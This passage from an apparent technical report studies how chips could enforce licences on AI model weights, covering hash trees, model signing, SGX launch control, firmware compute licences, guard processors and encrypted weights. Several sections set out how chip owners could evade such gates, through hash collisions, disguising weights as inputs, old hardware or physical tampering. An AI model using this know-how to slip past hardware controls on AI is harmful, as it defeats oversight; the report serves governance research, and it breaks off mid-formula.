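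### Weights split across chips or converted while loading

A 1 TiB model doesn't fit in the memory of one accelerator, so suppose that eight share it. If each takes an eighth of the layers, and the file stores the layers in order, each chip holds 32,768 consecutive blocks. It can hash these into its own small tree, then connect that tree to the root with only three more hashes, or 96 bytes. At 2 gigabytes per second per chip, all eight could finish in just over a minute.

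Operators often split each matrix across several chips so that they can all work on the same layer at once. If a matrix has 8,192 two-byte numbers in each row, a row occupies 16 KiB and a 4 MiB block holds 256 rows. When eight chips each take an eighth of the columns, each chip needs 2 KiB from every row, so its share is scattered over every block. It can't hash a block without the other seven chips' data. Either each chip reads the whole model, which multiplies the traffic by eight, or a trusted loader checks the blocks and then splits them. The issuer could also publish a separate root for each common way of splitting the model, although operators change their layouts whenever they change their hardware.

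Converting the weights causes a similar problem. Serving software may read 16-bit weights from disk, round them to 8 bits, and rearrange them to suit the chip. The bytes in the chip's memory then don't match any submitted file. Here too, a trusted component can check the original weights and convert them itself. Alternatively, the developer could convert the model once and get a licence for the result, which is simpler to check but ties each licence to one type of chip.

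### When the applicant chooses the file

To run a harmful model under an existing licence, an attacker has to find harmful weights with the same hash as the licensed model. For a hash of *n* bits, this takes around 2^*n* attempts, or 2^256 for SHA-256. But before applying for a licence, a dishonest applicant can make many variants of a harmless model and a harmful one, look for a harmless and a harmful variant with the same hash, and submit the harmless one to get a licence that covers both.

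Finding any two sets of weights with the same hash is far easier than matching the hash of a given set. It takes around 2^(*n*/2) attempts for an *n*-bit hash, for the same reason that a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday, while you'd need 253 people for an even chance that one of them shares yours. Variants are also easy to make, since changing the last bits of a model's billions of weights hardly affects what it does.

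Searching for a collision is still infeasible with SHA-256. But if the profile shortened the hash to 16 bytes to save space, the search would take about 2^64 attempts, which a well-funded attacker could manage. Weaknesses in the hash function can also help an attacker. In 2008, researchers used a known weakness in MD5, an older hash function, to get a commercial certificate authority to sign a harmless website certificate. They then moved the signature to a second certificate with the same hash, which let them act as a certificate authority.

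The issuer could add some protection by choosing a random number *r* after it receives the file, and licensing Hash(*r*, *W*) instead of Hash(*W*). The applicant couldn't search for a matching pair without knowing *r*. The chip would read *r* from the licence. But the same model would have a different hash under every issuer, so nobody could use the hash as the model's public name. A good hash function at full length is probably enough for now, as long as the profile allows the issuer to replace it.

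### How developers sign models now

Developers already have a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. An OMS signature is a file, separate from the model, that contains a manifest of the model's files and their hashes, and a signature over the whole manifest. OMS works with any model format and most kinds of key.

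One option is Sigstore, a service that lets developers sign models without guarding a long-lived key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer or the training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signature, so a company can notice if a rogue employee signs something in its name.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models, although IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs models as people upload them to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

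Checking the signatures is mostly voluntary. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that its NIM software automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but users have to verify the signature themselves. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Technology previews* describes the closest thing to a licence check, a feature that validates a model's signature before a workload starts and lets only verified models run. Red Hat doesn't recommend it for production yet. The people who run the cluster can presumably switch it off, so it only protects customers who want to use it.

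CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim a signer can make about a model: that it has a certain hash, that it came from a certain process and inputs, and that it has some other property, such as a benchmark score. The signature proves who made the claim but not that the claim is true, and CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Sharif adds in an internet draft that Sigstore signatures on model files don't cover the model's outputs or the origin of its training data.

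A signature on a file also doesn't show which file a company is running. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) said there was no way to guarantee that a developer who had trained a safe model had actually deployed it. Showing which model is running requires attestation as well as a signature, as in Tinfoil's service.

OMS signatures don't grant permission to run anything, so they can't replace a weight licence, but the two could share a hash. CoSAI suggests computing a single root hash from the manifest to identify the model in other documents, which could include a weight licence. CoSAI also allows separate hashes for parts of very large files, which would suit a hash tree.

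### Code, configuration and authority

Identifying a model by the exact hash of its weights is inconvenient for a developer who updates a model every week, or for customers who each want their own fine-tune. A licence could cover a wider class of models, but then the chip would have to measure something other than that hash.

DICE, a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, offers a useful way to separate the possibilities. It lets a device derive a secret from a hardware key and from measurements of the software that it starts. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE* distinguishes three main measurements:

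- **Code** is a hash of the program. For a program too large to hash entirely at the start, it can be the root of a hash tree, provided that something checks each piece as it loads.
- **Configuration** covers security-relevant settings, which may differ from one start to the next.
- **Authority** is a hash that represents whoever the device trusts to approve its code, usually by their public keys. If the device doesn't require approval, the value is 64 zero bytes.

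The profile also has a one-byte mode, such as normal or debug, and an optional hidden value. The device derives one secret from the whole profile, so that secret changes with every software update. It can derive a second secret from only the authority, the mode and the hidden value. This one stays the same after an update, so the new version of a program can decrypt data that the old version stored.

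For a model, the code measurement would be the root hash of the weights. The configuration would include the adapters, the numerical precision and the settings of the serving software. The authority would be the developer's set of signing keys. A licence can then require a match on any of these. Intel's SGX processors already identify programs by their code or their signer.

### A licence for anything an approved developer signs

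If the licence specifies only who may sign the weights, a developer can release a new version every day without asking the issuer. Quantised copies and format conversions need no separate licences, as long as the developer signs them. A 4-bit copy made by a customer would also need the developer's signature.

In exchange, the issuer gives up control over what the developer signs. The developer might release a version with weaker safeguards, or lose control of its signing system. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes an example of the second problem at Ultralytics, whose computer vision software is widely used. In December 2024, attackers published malicious releases through the project's own release process, so the releases carried valid attestations. The attackers then uploaded more with a stolen access token, and these had no attestations. A check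 for the right signer would have stopped only the later releases. Licences for exact hashes would have stopped both sets, unless the issuer had approved the malicious files.

Nesbitt points out in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026) that a stored hash can show that a file's bytes haven't changed, but not that they were the right bytes to begin with. An issuer that licenses a hash without checking where the file came from could license a malicious file for months.

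The identity of a signer can also change. IBM's instructions for verifying Granite 4.2 and earlier use Sigstore to check for a particular IBM email identity, while those for version 5.0 onwards check a chain of certificates that ends at the company DigiCert. A chip that recognised only the old identity would reject the new models. Pigweed's profile allows for a change of key by making the authority measurement represent all the permitted keys. It records the key actually used separately, under configuration.

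### A licence for documented descendants

The issuer could instead approve one model and everything derived from it. Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution defines when one model descends from another. Exact copies, fine-tunes, adapters, quantised versions and merges all count, as do distilled models, which learn from an older model's outputs. Models trained separately from scratch don't count as related, even if they share an architecture, tokeniser or training data. Nor do two sizes of the same model family, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B.

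Documentation is a weak basis in practice for deciding whether one model derives from another. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that over 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parent, and the site doesn't verify the parents listed for the rest. CoSAI proposes chains of signatures, in which everyone who modifies a model signs a statement of what they started with and what they did. But someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the chain out.

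Forensic methods can fill some of the gaps. In a test on 15 real models with well-documented histories, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found the right parent for all 13 that had one, with no false matches. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, used weights alone to separate fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from independent models, without error on their benchmarks. Their method classed distilled models as unrelated, because distillation transfers behaviour without copying weights. Cisco's definition counts distilled models as descendants, but these methods cannot detect that relationship.

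It's also harder to tell which of two related models came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses geometry to find out. Suppose two fine-tunes start from the same parent and move equal distances in unrelated directions. The three models then form a triangle with a right angle at the parent and 45-degree angles at the two children, so the parent is the model at the widest angle.

None of this evidence suits an automatic check on a chip. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that their tool can withstand deliberate evasion, since attackers have defeated fingerprints that once seemed robust. Disputes can continue even when the numbers look clear. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weight patterns of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model, while unrelated pairs score around 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's.

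The larger objection is that ancestry is the wrong property for a safety licence. A fine-tune that removes every safeguard is still a descendant of the original model, and its maker may document it honestly. The issuer could limit the licence to certain kinds of change, such as quantisation by an approved converter that signs its output. That would remove a lot of paperwork without allowing fine-tunes. Ancestry might be more useful for a ban, such as one on everything derived from a model with a known backdoor. But Cisco's rule treats doubtful pairs as unrelated to avoid false accusations, so a ban that used it would let the doubtful models run.

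### A licence for weights together with software

An issuer that worries about adapters, or wants to ensure that an output filter is running, can license the weights only for use with particular software. In DICE terms, the issuer fixes the serving program's code and configuration as well as the hash of the weights. The profile supports this because each program can measure the next one it starts.

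The Weight Custody Manifest, released by the company OPAQUE in September 2026, takes this approach to protect developers' secret weights. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a manifest that identifies the weights and lists hashes of approved serving software. The manifest can also link to an OMS signature. In a demonstration, the system released a key to the approved software and refused it to a modified version. This shows that the logic works, but Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that the public version uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real hardware, including an NVIDIA H100.

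The drawback is that every software update needs approval, even an urgent security fix. If the issuer takes two weeks to approve a fix, operators have to run vulnerable software in the meantime or shut the model down. An approved hash also identifies the software without making it safe. The Agentic AI Foundation article points out that a program with an approved function for exporting the weights still has that function. The issuer would have to check each version of the serving software for ways to load an unapproved adapter.

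For the 1 TiB model, the best default is probably an exact hash of the weights plus a short configuration rule that forbids unlicensed adapters. The issuer could add separate licences for the developer's own quantised copies. Operators could still update most of their software, but the part that loads adapters has to enforce the rule, and the chip needs a way to verify that it does.

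## How a chip could enforce the check

A chip can verify a licence in milliseconds, but it has no built-in way to tell which numbers in its memory are a model's weights. An accelerator mainly multiplies arrays, in the same way for a chatbot as for a weather forecast. Its software determines which arrays are used as weights.

### Why the gate must also control programs

If a chip hashes every array labelled "weights" and blocks those without a licence, an operator could evade the check by presenting unlicensed weights as other data. A layer of a model multiplies an input *X* by a weight matrix *W*, and *WᵀXᵀ* contains the same numbers as *XW* in a different order, so the operator could swap the labels and present *W* as the input. The operator could also load a licensed model, leave it idle, and send the unlicensed weights to a second program as ordinary data.

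The gate therefore has to control which programs run as well as which weights they use. An approved program would read its weights only from a region of memory that the gate has hashed, and would accept only a restricted kind of input from the user, such as text. Signing a program doesn't limit which weights it can process, so the approved programs would have to be much narrower than the general-purpose libraries that most AI developers use.

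*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version of this in which developers can reach the hardware only through a framework with a limited set of functions. Some forbidden workloads then become impossible to write, and the framework can check others automatically. The drawback is that developers have to adapt their work to the framework. A chemist who simulates proteins on the same chips would need somebody to approve the simulation program, even though it has nothing to do with AI models.

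Exempting small groups of chips could spare the chemist. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that chips in a small cluster could run anything, as long as they exchange data with the outside only slowly. The hardware could lift this limit for a workload that a regulator has signed, such as inference on a model known to be safe. Such a signature is nearly a weight licence. But the exemption makes most sense for training, which can take many thousands of chips. The 1 TiB model fits on eight chips, so exempting clusters of eight would let anyone run an unlicensed version of it. If the weights are 8-bit numbers, a 4-bit copy would fit on four chips.

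### Four places for the gate

A designer could put the check in the driver (the software through which a server's main processor controls the accelerator), in the chip's firmware, in a separate processor that protects the chip, or in the chip's circuits.

| Place | Who controls it | What it can see | What the machine's owner could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | The chip maker writes it, but the owner installs it | Programs and data on their way to the chip | Edit or replace the driver |
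| Firmware | The chip maker, who signs it | Potentially everything on the chip | Refuse updates, or attack the hardware that checks the signature |
| Guarding processor | Whoever can sign its updates, perhaps several parties jointly | Traffic to and from the chip, and perhaps its memory | Bypass the guard, unless an enclosure prevents it |
| Circuits | The designer, until the factory makes the chip | Only the signals wired to the gate | Very little without altering the silicon |

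The driver is the quickest place to add a check, but also the weakest. The LessWrong proposal to use CUDA would put the check at about this level. Petrie and Aarne discuss software that runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. This can give an auditor good evidence about a workload, but it doesn't stop the owner from running a different program without the check. The firmware could reject an unapproved driver, but then the firmware would be enforcing the check.

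Firmware has much better access to the weights. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU, and some of them run a component with full access to the GPU's memory controllers. Firmware on that component could find the weights and hash them, although it would probably need a dedicated circuit to hash a terabyte quickly. Outsiders would have trouble confirming that the firmware on a proprietary chip does only what its maker claims.

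A separate processor can be small, simple and open to inspection. A gate in the circuits is the hardest to remove but also the hardest to repair, because any design mistake stays in every chip.

### Intel's launch control

Intel has already built chips that check a hash before letting software start. Its SGX technology, released in 2015, lets a program run inside an enclave, an area of memory that even the operating system can't read. On the early chips, Intel decided which enclaves could run.

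The permission took the form of a launch token of 304 bytes. According to *EINIT*, Intel's reference for the instruction that starts an enclave, the token contains the enclave's hash, a hash of its signer's public key, and its attributes, such as whether it runs in debug mode. A special program called the Launch Enclave issues the token, and the processor then performs these checks:

1. Verify the signature on a description that comes with the enclave, using the public key in that description.
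2. Finish computing the enclave's hash, and compare it with the one in the description.
3. Hash the signer's public key, and check that the enclave's attributes match those the signer specified.
4. If there is no valid token, compare the hash of the signer's key with a value in the processor's registers. Only the launch authority's own enclaves pass.
5. If there is a token, derive a secret launch key inside the processor and use it to check the token's authentication code, which shows that the Launch Enclave on this processor made the token and that nobody has altered it.
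6. Compare the enclave's hash, signer and attributes with those in the token, and start the enclave only if they all match.

This closely resembles a weight licence. The processor computes the hash itself, and one of its error codes is called SGX_INVALID_LICENSE. Unlike an attribute certificate, the token works on only one processor and relies on a secret key rather than a public one. An accelerator could use both. A small trusted program could check the full certificate once, including its dates and targets, and then issue a local token that simpler hardware can check each time the model loads.

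However, SGX has an advantage that accelerators lack, because the processor has special instructions for creating enclaves. These copy each page of the program into protected memory, and nothing in the enclave can run until the final check succeeds. Software outside an enclave needed no token from Intel, so someone whose enclave Intel rejected could still run the same code without the protection. To enforce a weight licence, an accelerator would have to keep its matrix multipliers switched off until an equivalent check had succeeded.

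### How Intel gave up control

The registers in step 4 determine who the launch authority is. According to Intel's processor manual, they contain the hash of Intel's own key after every reset. On newer chips, a setting determines whether system software can write a different hash there. Intel calls this flexible launch control.

Customers had been asking for flexible launch control, but Selvaraj told one of them on Intel's forum that no production processor supported it yet. *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (Intel, 2018) says that large enterprises and service providers consistently wanted to build their own attestation services. Those services needed enclaves with access to an identifier unique to each machine, and Intel had used launch control partly to prevent abuse of that identifier. Flexible launch control let a machine's owner decide which enclaves got access. Intel (2019) presented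 it as a way for data centres to set their own security policies.

Linux developers made the change a condition of support. Sakkinen (2019), in *SGX Upstreaming Story*, recalls that Intel's first attempt to add SGX to Linux, in April 2016, allowed "Only Intel blessed enclaves :(". By November 2020, the driver described in Sakkinen (2020) would "decline to work on hardware which is locked to Intel's root of trust". During the same review, Lutomirski (2020) wrote that "Upstream Linux wants nothing to do with Intel's developer licensing." The code went through more than 40 rounds of review, according to Phoronix's *After Years Of Work With 40+ Revisions*, before Linus Torvalds merged it in December 2020.

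Linux still works only with writable registers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)* explains that writable registers give the kernel full control over launch policy. Just before an enclave starts, the driver sets the registers to match whoever signed it. This briefly makes the signer the launch authority, so the chip still runs the check in step 4, but the check always passes.

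An accelerator with a weight gate could easily end up with a writable issuer key too, because large customers would have strong reasons to ask to install their own issuer's key. The Linux developers did not have a veto, since Intel distributed SGX support separately. But a chip maker that wants to sell to everyone has little reason to defend a restriction its customers dislike. A government that wanted the gate to last would probably have to forbid writable keys by law.

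### Petrie's compute licence in firmware

AI governance researchers have mostly designed gates for the simpler purpose of limiting how much work a chip does. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each compute licence has an ID number and allows one specific chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for an AI chip.

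The chip first checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware. It then works as follows:

1. Look in memory for a licence that names this chip, has a higher ID than any licence used before, allows a reasonable number of cycles, and carries the regulator's signature.
2. If there isn't one, report an error and do no computation.
3. If there is one, record its ID permanently and add its cycles to the allowance.
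4. Subtract cycles from the allowance as the chip works. When none remain, stop and return to step 1.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. NVIDIA's public documentation suggested that its H100 chip already had the most important security features. One of these is rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling older firmware that has no licence check. The chip keeps a counter that can only go up and rejects any firmware with a version number below it.

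Rollback protection doesn't help against a flaw in the newest version that a chip has seen. If the manufacturer signs a faulty release, an owner can install it, refuse all later updates and exploit the fault indefinitely. The chip also has to record used licences, most safely in tiny fuses that it can blow but not restore. Petrie thought that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of these to spare, in which case the regulator would have to issue a few large licences instead of many small ones.

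Some of this would be easier if the licence named weights. Operators would be expected to reuse a weight licence every time the model loads, whereas reusing a compute licence is cheating. The chip would need no meter or record of used licences, although it would need a way to tell when a licence has expired. The regulator's public key could stay in the firmware, as in Petrie's design.

The hard part would be ensuring that the chip computes only with the weights whose signature it has checked. Petrie's firmware can count clock cycles regardless of what they are used for, but a weight gate would have to find the weights, hash them, prevent later changes, and block programs that could bring in other weights. Petrie notes that a compute licence is probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because it doesn't have to distinguish between types of work.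 A weight licence would have to make that distinction. The mining limits are a discouraging precedent, since NVIDIA accidentally disabled them on one model of card within weeks by publishing a test driver.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Firmware has a single check that an attacker can try to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip instead. Each block controls some minor but essential operation, such as sending a packet of data left or right. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control, because a fault in any part of the chip would spoil the computation.

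When the chip starts, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it through the chip's owner to the authority, which signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and, if it is valid, adds to its allowance. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero. A licence cannot be reused because the next request will contain a different random number.

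Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly to check the signature. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Petrie also suggests mixing several designs, including some that don't use public-key cryptography, so that no single discovery would open them all.

If the example fleet of five million accelerators had 10,000 blocks per chip, and every block needed a new licence each day, the authority would have to sign 50 billion a day, or about 580,000 per second. A single weight licence, by contrast, could cover the whole fleet.

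Adapting the blocks to check weights directly looks impractical. A block that routes packets handles a tiny part of the chip's traffic, and it couldn't hash a terabyte of weights or recognise a model from that traffic. A central unit could hash the weights and send the result to all the blocks, which would each compare it with a signed licence. But an attacker could then target the central unit or its wiring, and the design would lose much of the benefit of having thousands of blocks.

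It might be better to use the blocks to ensure that the chip's firmware checks the weights. The authority would sign a chip's random numbers only if the chip first proved that it was running firmware with an up-to-date weight check. The compute licence would keep the owner from removing the firmware, and the firmware would check the weights. The chip would also again need regular contact with an authority, which a published weight licence otherwise avoids.

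### A guard on the data path

The flexHEG project (for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees") takes a broader approach. Its hardware consists of a "Guarantee Processor", which checks what the accelerator is doing, and a secure enclosure around the processor and accelerator. In the most ambitious design, which Petrie and Aarne call an Interlock, all data and instructions for the accelerator must pass through a component that the Guarantee Processor can read and control. The checks then don't depend on the accelerator being trustworthy or on the details of its internal design.

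The people who set the rules could change them by updating the guard's software. To keep any government or company from doing this alone, the guard could require signatures from a minimum number of parties, such as five out of seven.

A proposal in the 2024 flexHEG report by Petrie and colleagues comes closest to what a weight licence needs. Inference chips would refuse to run any model above a certain size without a receipt showing that it had passed certain evaluations. An attribute certificate containing the root of the model's hash tree could replace the receipt, and the guard would check the weights against that root as they arrived.

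Speed matters more here than in firmware, because all traffic passes through the guard. An H100 can receive about 128 gigabytes per second from the rest of the server, so an eighth of the 1 TiB model could arrive in about a second. Hashing it at that rate would take a dedicated circuit or 64 processor cores, each handling 2 gigabytes per second. Traffic between neighbouring chips can reach 900 gigabytes per second, and traffic between a chip and its own memory about 3 terabytes per second. Petrie and Aarne estimate that just encrypting and authenticating the traffic between chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of an H100's.

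Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outsiders to build an Interlock, since data-centre operators can already swap it for another maker's. This suits training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data over the network, better than it suits a weight licence. A server with eight accelerators might load the 1 TiB model from its own drives, so the weights would never pass through the network card. The card could read the accelerators' memory directly, but they warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake what it reads.

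The guard also needs information about what the accelerator is computing. Petrie and Aarne would have developers declare their workloads as a series of basic operations on blocks of memory. A developer could declare a simple model in full before it runs. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, and the text determines which ones, so the developer's software would have to declare those operations as they happen.

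Petrie and Aarne estimate that such a log might grow by 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator. A training run on 100,000 chips would then produce a gigabyte per second, which is too much for every guard to store, but a model running on eight chips would produce only about 7 gigabytes a day. To catch false declarations, the guard could repeat a random sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like the guard to match one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell GPU, which would let it repeat about 0.5% of the work.

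The project is at an early stage. The 2024 report describes a planned prototype that would cost under $5,000 per unit but would not meet all the security requirements. The 2025 report estimates that a full version would need $10 million to $100 million of research and could be in use within two to four years if it were easy to connect to existing hardware. Otherwise it would have to wait for chip designers to build it in.

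### Checking once or continuously

The simplest gate checks the weights only when they load. This takes about a minute at the start and adds no overhead afterwards, but it misses any later change. The owner might train the model further, or another device in the server might overwrite some of the weights.

The gate could prevent most of this by locking the memory after the check. SGX processors already do something similar. They keep their own record of what access each page of an enclave allows, so the operating system can't make a read-only page writable. Locking the memory would also separate permission to run a model from permission to train it, because training has to change the weights and a chip licensed only for inference would never unlock them.

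If the gate can't lock the memory, it can keep checking, which takes little computation with the hash tree. At 2 gigabytes per second, the guard could test 500 random blocks out of a chip's 32,768 in about a second. If somebody had altered 1% of the blocks, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every block, so the guard would probably catch it on the first block it tested. A single altered block is harder to find, but a guard that spent 1% of its time on hashing would get through every block in about two hours.

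Catching an adapter requires control over the program, because neither locking the weights nor testing them would detect one. The best arrangement is probably to hash and lock the weights at loading, and to check continuously that the chip is running the approved program.

### Chips already sold

None of this affects a chip without a gate. Firmware is the only one of the four options that could add a reasonably strong gate to existing chips without new hardware, but the chips' owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could require owners to install the update, or make it easier for those who do to get approval for future chip purchases. A manufacturer could make the update a condition of the warranty. Owners would then use attestation to prove that they had installed it and could not return to the old firmware. These incentives work on a cloud company that buys new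 chips every year, but they have hardly any effect on a criminal using second-hand chips.

New hardware would take years to replace the old. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add a guard to all leading designs. The previous generation of chips would remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work began in January 2027, the changeover would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

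Even that estimate is too optimistic for a weight licence, because it concerns the large clusters that train new models. Old chips can run a finished model long after they are useless for training a competitive one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 14 could hold the 1 TiB model. Anyone with two ordinary eight-GPU servers from 2023 could run it without a licence for as long as the machines lasted.

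Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their rule on cluster size. If the world already has enough unrestricted chips to build a cluster of a certain power, forbidding smaller clusters of new chips achieves little. By the same reasoning, a weight licence can do little about models that run well on chips already sold. It could matter more for future models that are too large or too slow on old hardware, or for serving millions of users at once. A developer with secret weights could also encrypt them so that only chips with a gate can use them.

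If the guard is a separate part, someone might also divert new accelerators from the supply chain before the factory attaches it. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two cryptographically, so that an accelerator works only with its own guard.

### Physical tampering

Petrie accepts that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attack, but argues that attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report, NVIDIA didn't claim that its confidential-computing system could resist sophisticated physical tampering. O'Gara and colleagues list robust protection against tampering among the open challenges for all such mechanisms.

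The best protection on the market comes from enclosures that detect an intrusion and erase the secrets inside. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM device. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By 2025, Petrie and Aarne concluded that states probably could, though the cost per device was unknown.

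Enclosures for accelerators are also harder to build. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape through a barrier that keeps tools out. Chips fail and need repair, which is difficult if opening the enclosure destroys them. False alarms would be expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, a fleet of five million accelerators would lose 5,000 a year.

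Large memories are also hard to protect. Early SGX processors used a hash tree to detect tampering with enclave data outside the chip. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this didn't scale to large memories because each change to the data meant updating the tree. Intel's later server chips encrypt the data but have no such tree, so they don't stop an attacker from altering the data or putting back an old copy. Model weights should be easier to protect because they don't change during inference, so their tree wouldn't need updating.

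The greatest difficulty for a weight licence is that an attacker needs only a few chips. Petrie's security blocks are meant to stop people from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation, which is a sensible goal for a rule about training. If an attack costs $100,000 per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips costs $1 billion, but unlocking the eight that can run the 1 TiB model costs $800,000, which a criminal group could afford.

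Inspections have the same weakness. If inspectors examined a random 1% of the fleet for signs of tampering, they would almost certainly catch an owner who had altered 10,000 chips, but they would have only about an 8% chance of catching one who had altered eight.

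## Encrypting weights so that only approved hardware can use them

Encryption stops protected weights from running on unapproved chips, because those chips never receive the key. It therefore restricts people who have a copy of the weights, whereas a weight licence restricts which weights a chip's owner can run on it.

| | Weight licence | Encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the restriction | A regulator or other issuer | Usually the model's developer |
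| Adversary | The chip's owner | A thief, or the operator of the machine that runs the model |
| What the adversary already has | The chip and readable weights | The encrypted files, and perhaps the machine |
| What the adversary lacks | A licence for those weights | The key |
| If the mechanism fails | The compromised chips run unlicensed weights | A readable copy escapes, and any suitable chip can run it |

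A successful attack on encryption does much more damage than one on a licence check. Someone who physically disables the licence check on eight accelerators can run an unlicensed model on those eight, but has to repeat the attack to unlock more. If the attacker instead extracts the unencrypted weights, even once, they can post them online, and encrypting the model again won't protect the copies already released.

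Encryption works even if most of the world's chips lack the new feature. An old accelerator doesn't check weight licences, but it still can't run an encrypted model without the key. Encryption doesn't restrain the developer, who has both the key and the original weights.

### Releasing the key after attestation

The hardware for this is already on sale. Confidential computing runs a program in memory that the machine's operator can't read, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for it on the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. One use is to run a secret model in a customer's own data centre. A bank, for example, could use the model without seeing its weights or sending data outside the building.

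NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the procedure, which for the bank would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a virtual machine containing the software that will run them. It gives a key server the decryption key and a policy that describes the approved hardware and software.
2. The bank starts the virtual machine on its own server. The weights are still encrypted.
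3. A verifier sends the virtual machine a fresh random number.
4. The virtual machine returns signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own software, tied to that number so that the bank can't reuse it on another machine.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and out-of-date evidence.
6. If everything matches, the key server sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
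7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts to answer requests.

The weights still have to move from the processor to the GPU. In one method, described by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the data passes through ordinary memory encrypted and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Eight GPUs could therefore receive the 1 TiB model in about 14 seconds, much less time than a single drive would take to read it.

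Once the model is running, confidential computing slows it by only 1 to 3% if the operator configures the software well, but by 30 to 40% with common default settings. Asad and Grunseid traced much of the difference to the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In their test program, sending 181 separate commands per step made the model 2.4 times slower. Recording all the commands in advance and sending them as one unit reduced the slowdown to 4%. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13%, because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports slowdowns of 1 to 7.5% for inference on a newer chip.

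Security is the bigger concern. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through signals such as timing or power use), flaws in the software that runs the model, and a compromised administrator of the key server. The GPU also blocks outside access to its memory but doesn't encrypt the weights stored there, so someone who probes the hardware or bypasses the firmware can recover them, as *CloakLM* (2026) points out.

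The Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security demonstrated a similar arrangement in 2023. An AI "custodian" leased a model to an untrusted borrower, with a usage meter and an off-switch that the borrower couldn't remove. The institute warned that the demonstration was not ready to deploy, because it ran on Intel processors rather than GPUs and some hardware attacks still needed a remedy. GPUs have since largely solved the speed problem, but they have not solved the problem of hardware attacks.

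Developers have a commercial reason to want this protection, but not to want weight licences. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators, Microsoft is working with OpenAI to bring confidential computing to its cloud, and Amazon is doing the same with Anthropic.

### Locking a model to a chip's quirks

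A model can also be tied to hardware without a key server. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tried to do this using the peculiarities of the chips themselves. They distinguished "soft" locks, which make a model worse or slower on the wrong hardware, from "hard" locks, which make it useless there.

One soft lock relies on pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero so that chips with the right circuits can skip them. The developer trains the model further to minimise

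*L*(*p*₁) + λ(ε − *L*(*p*₂))²

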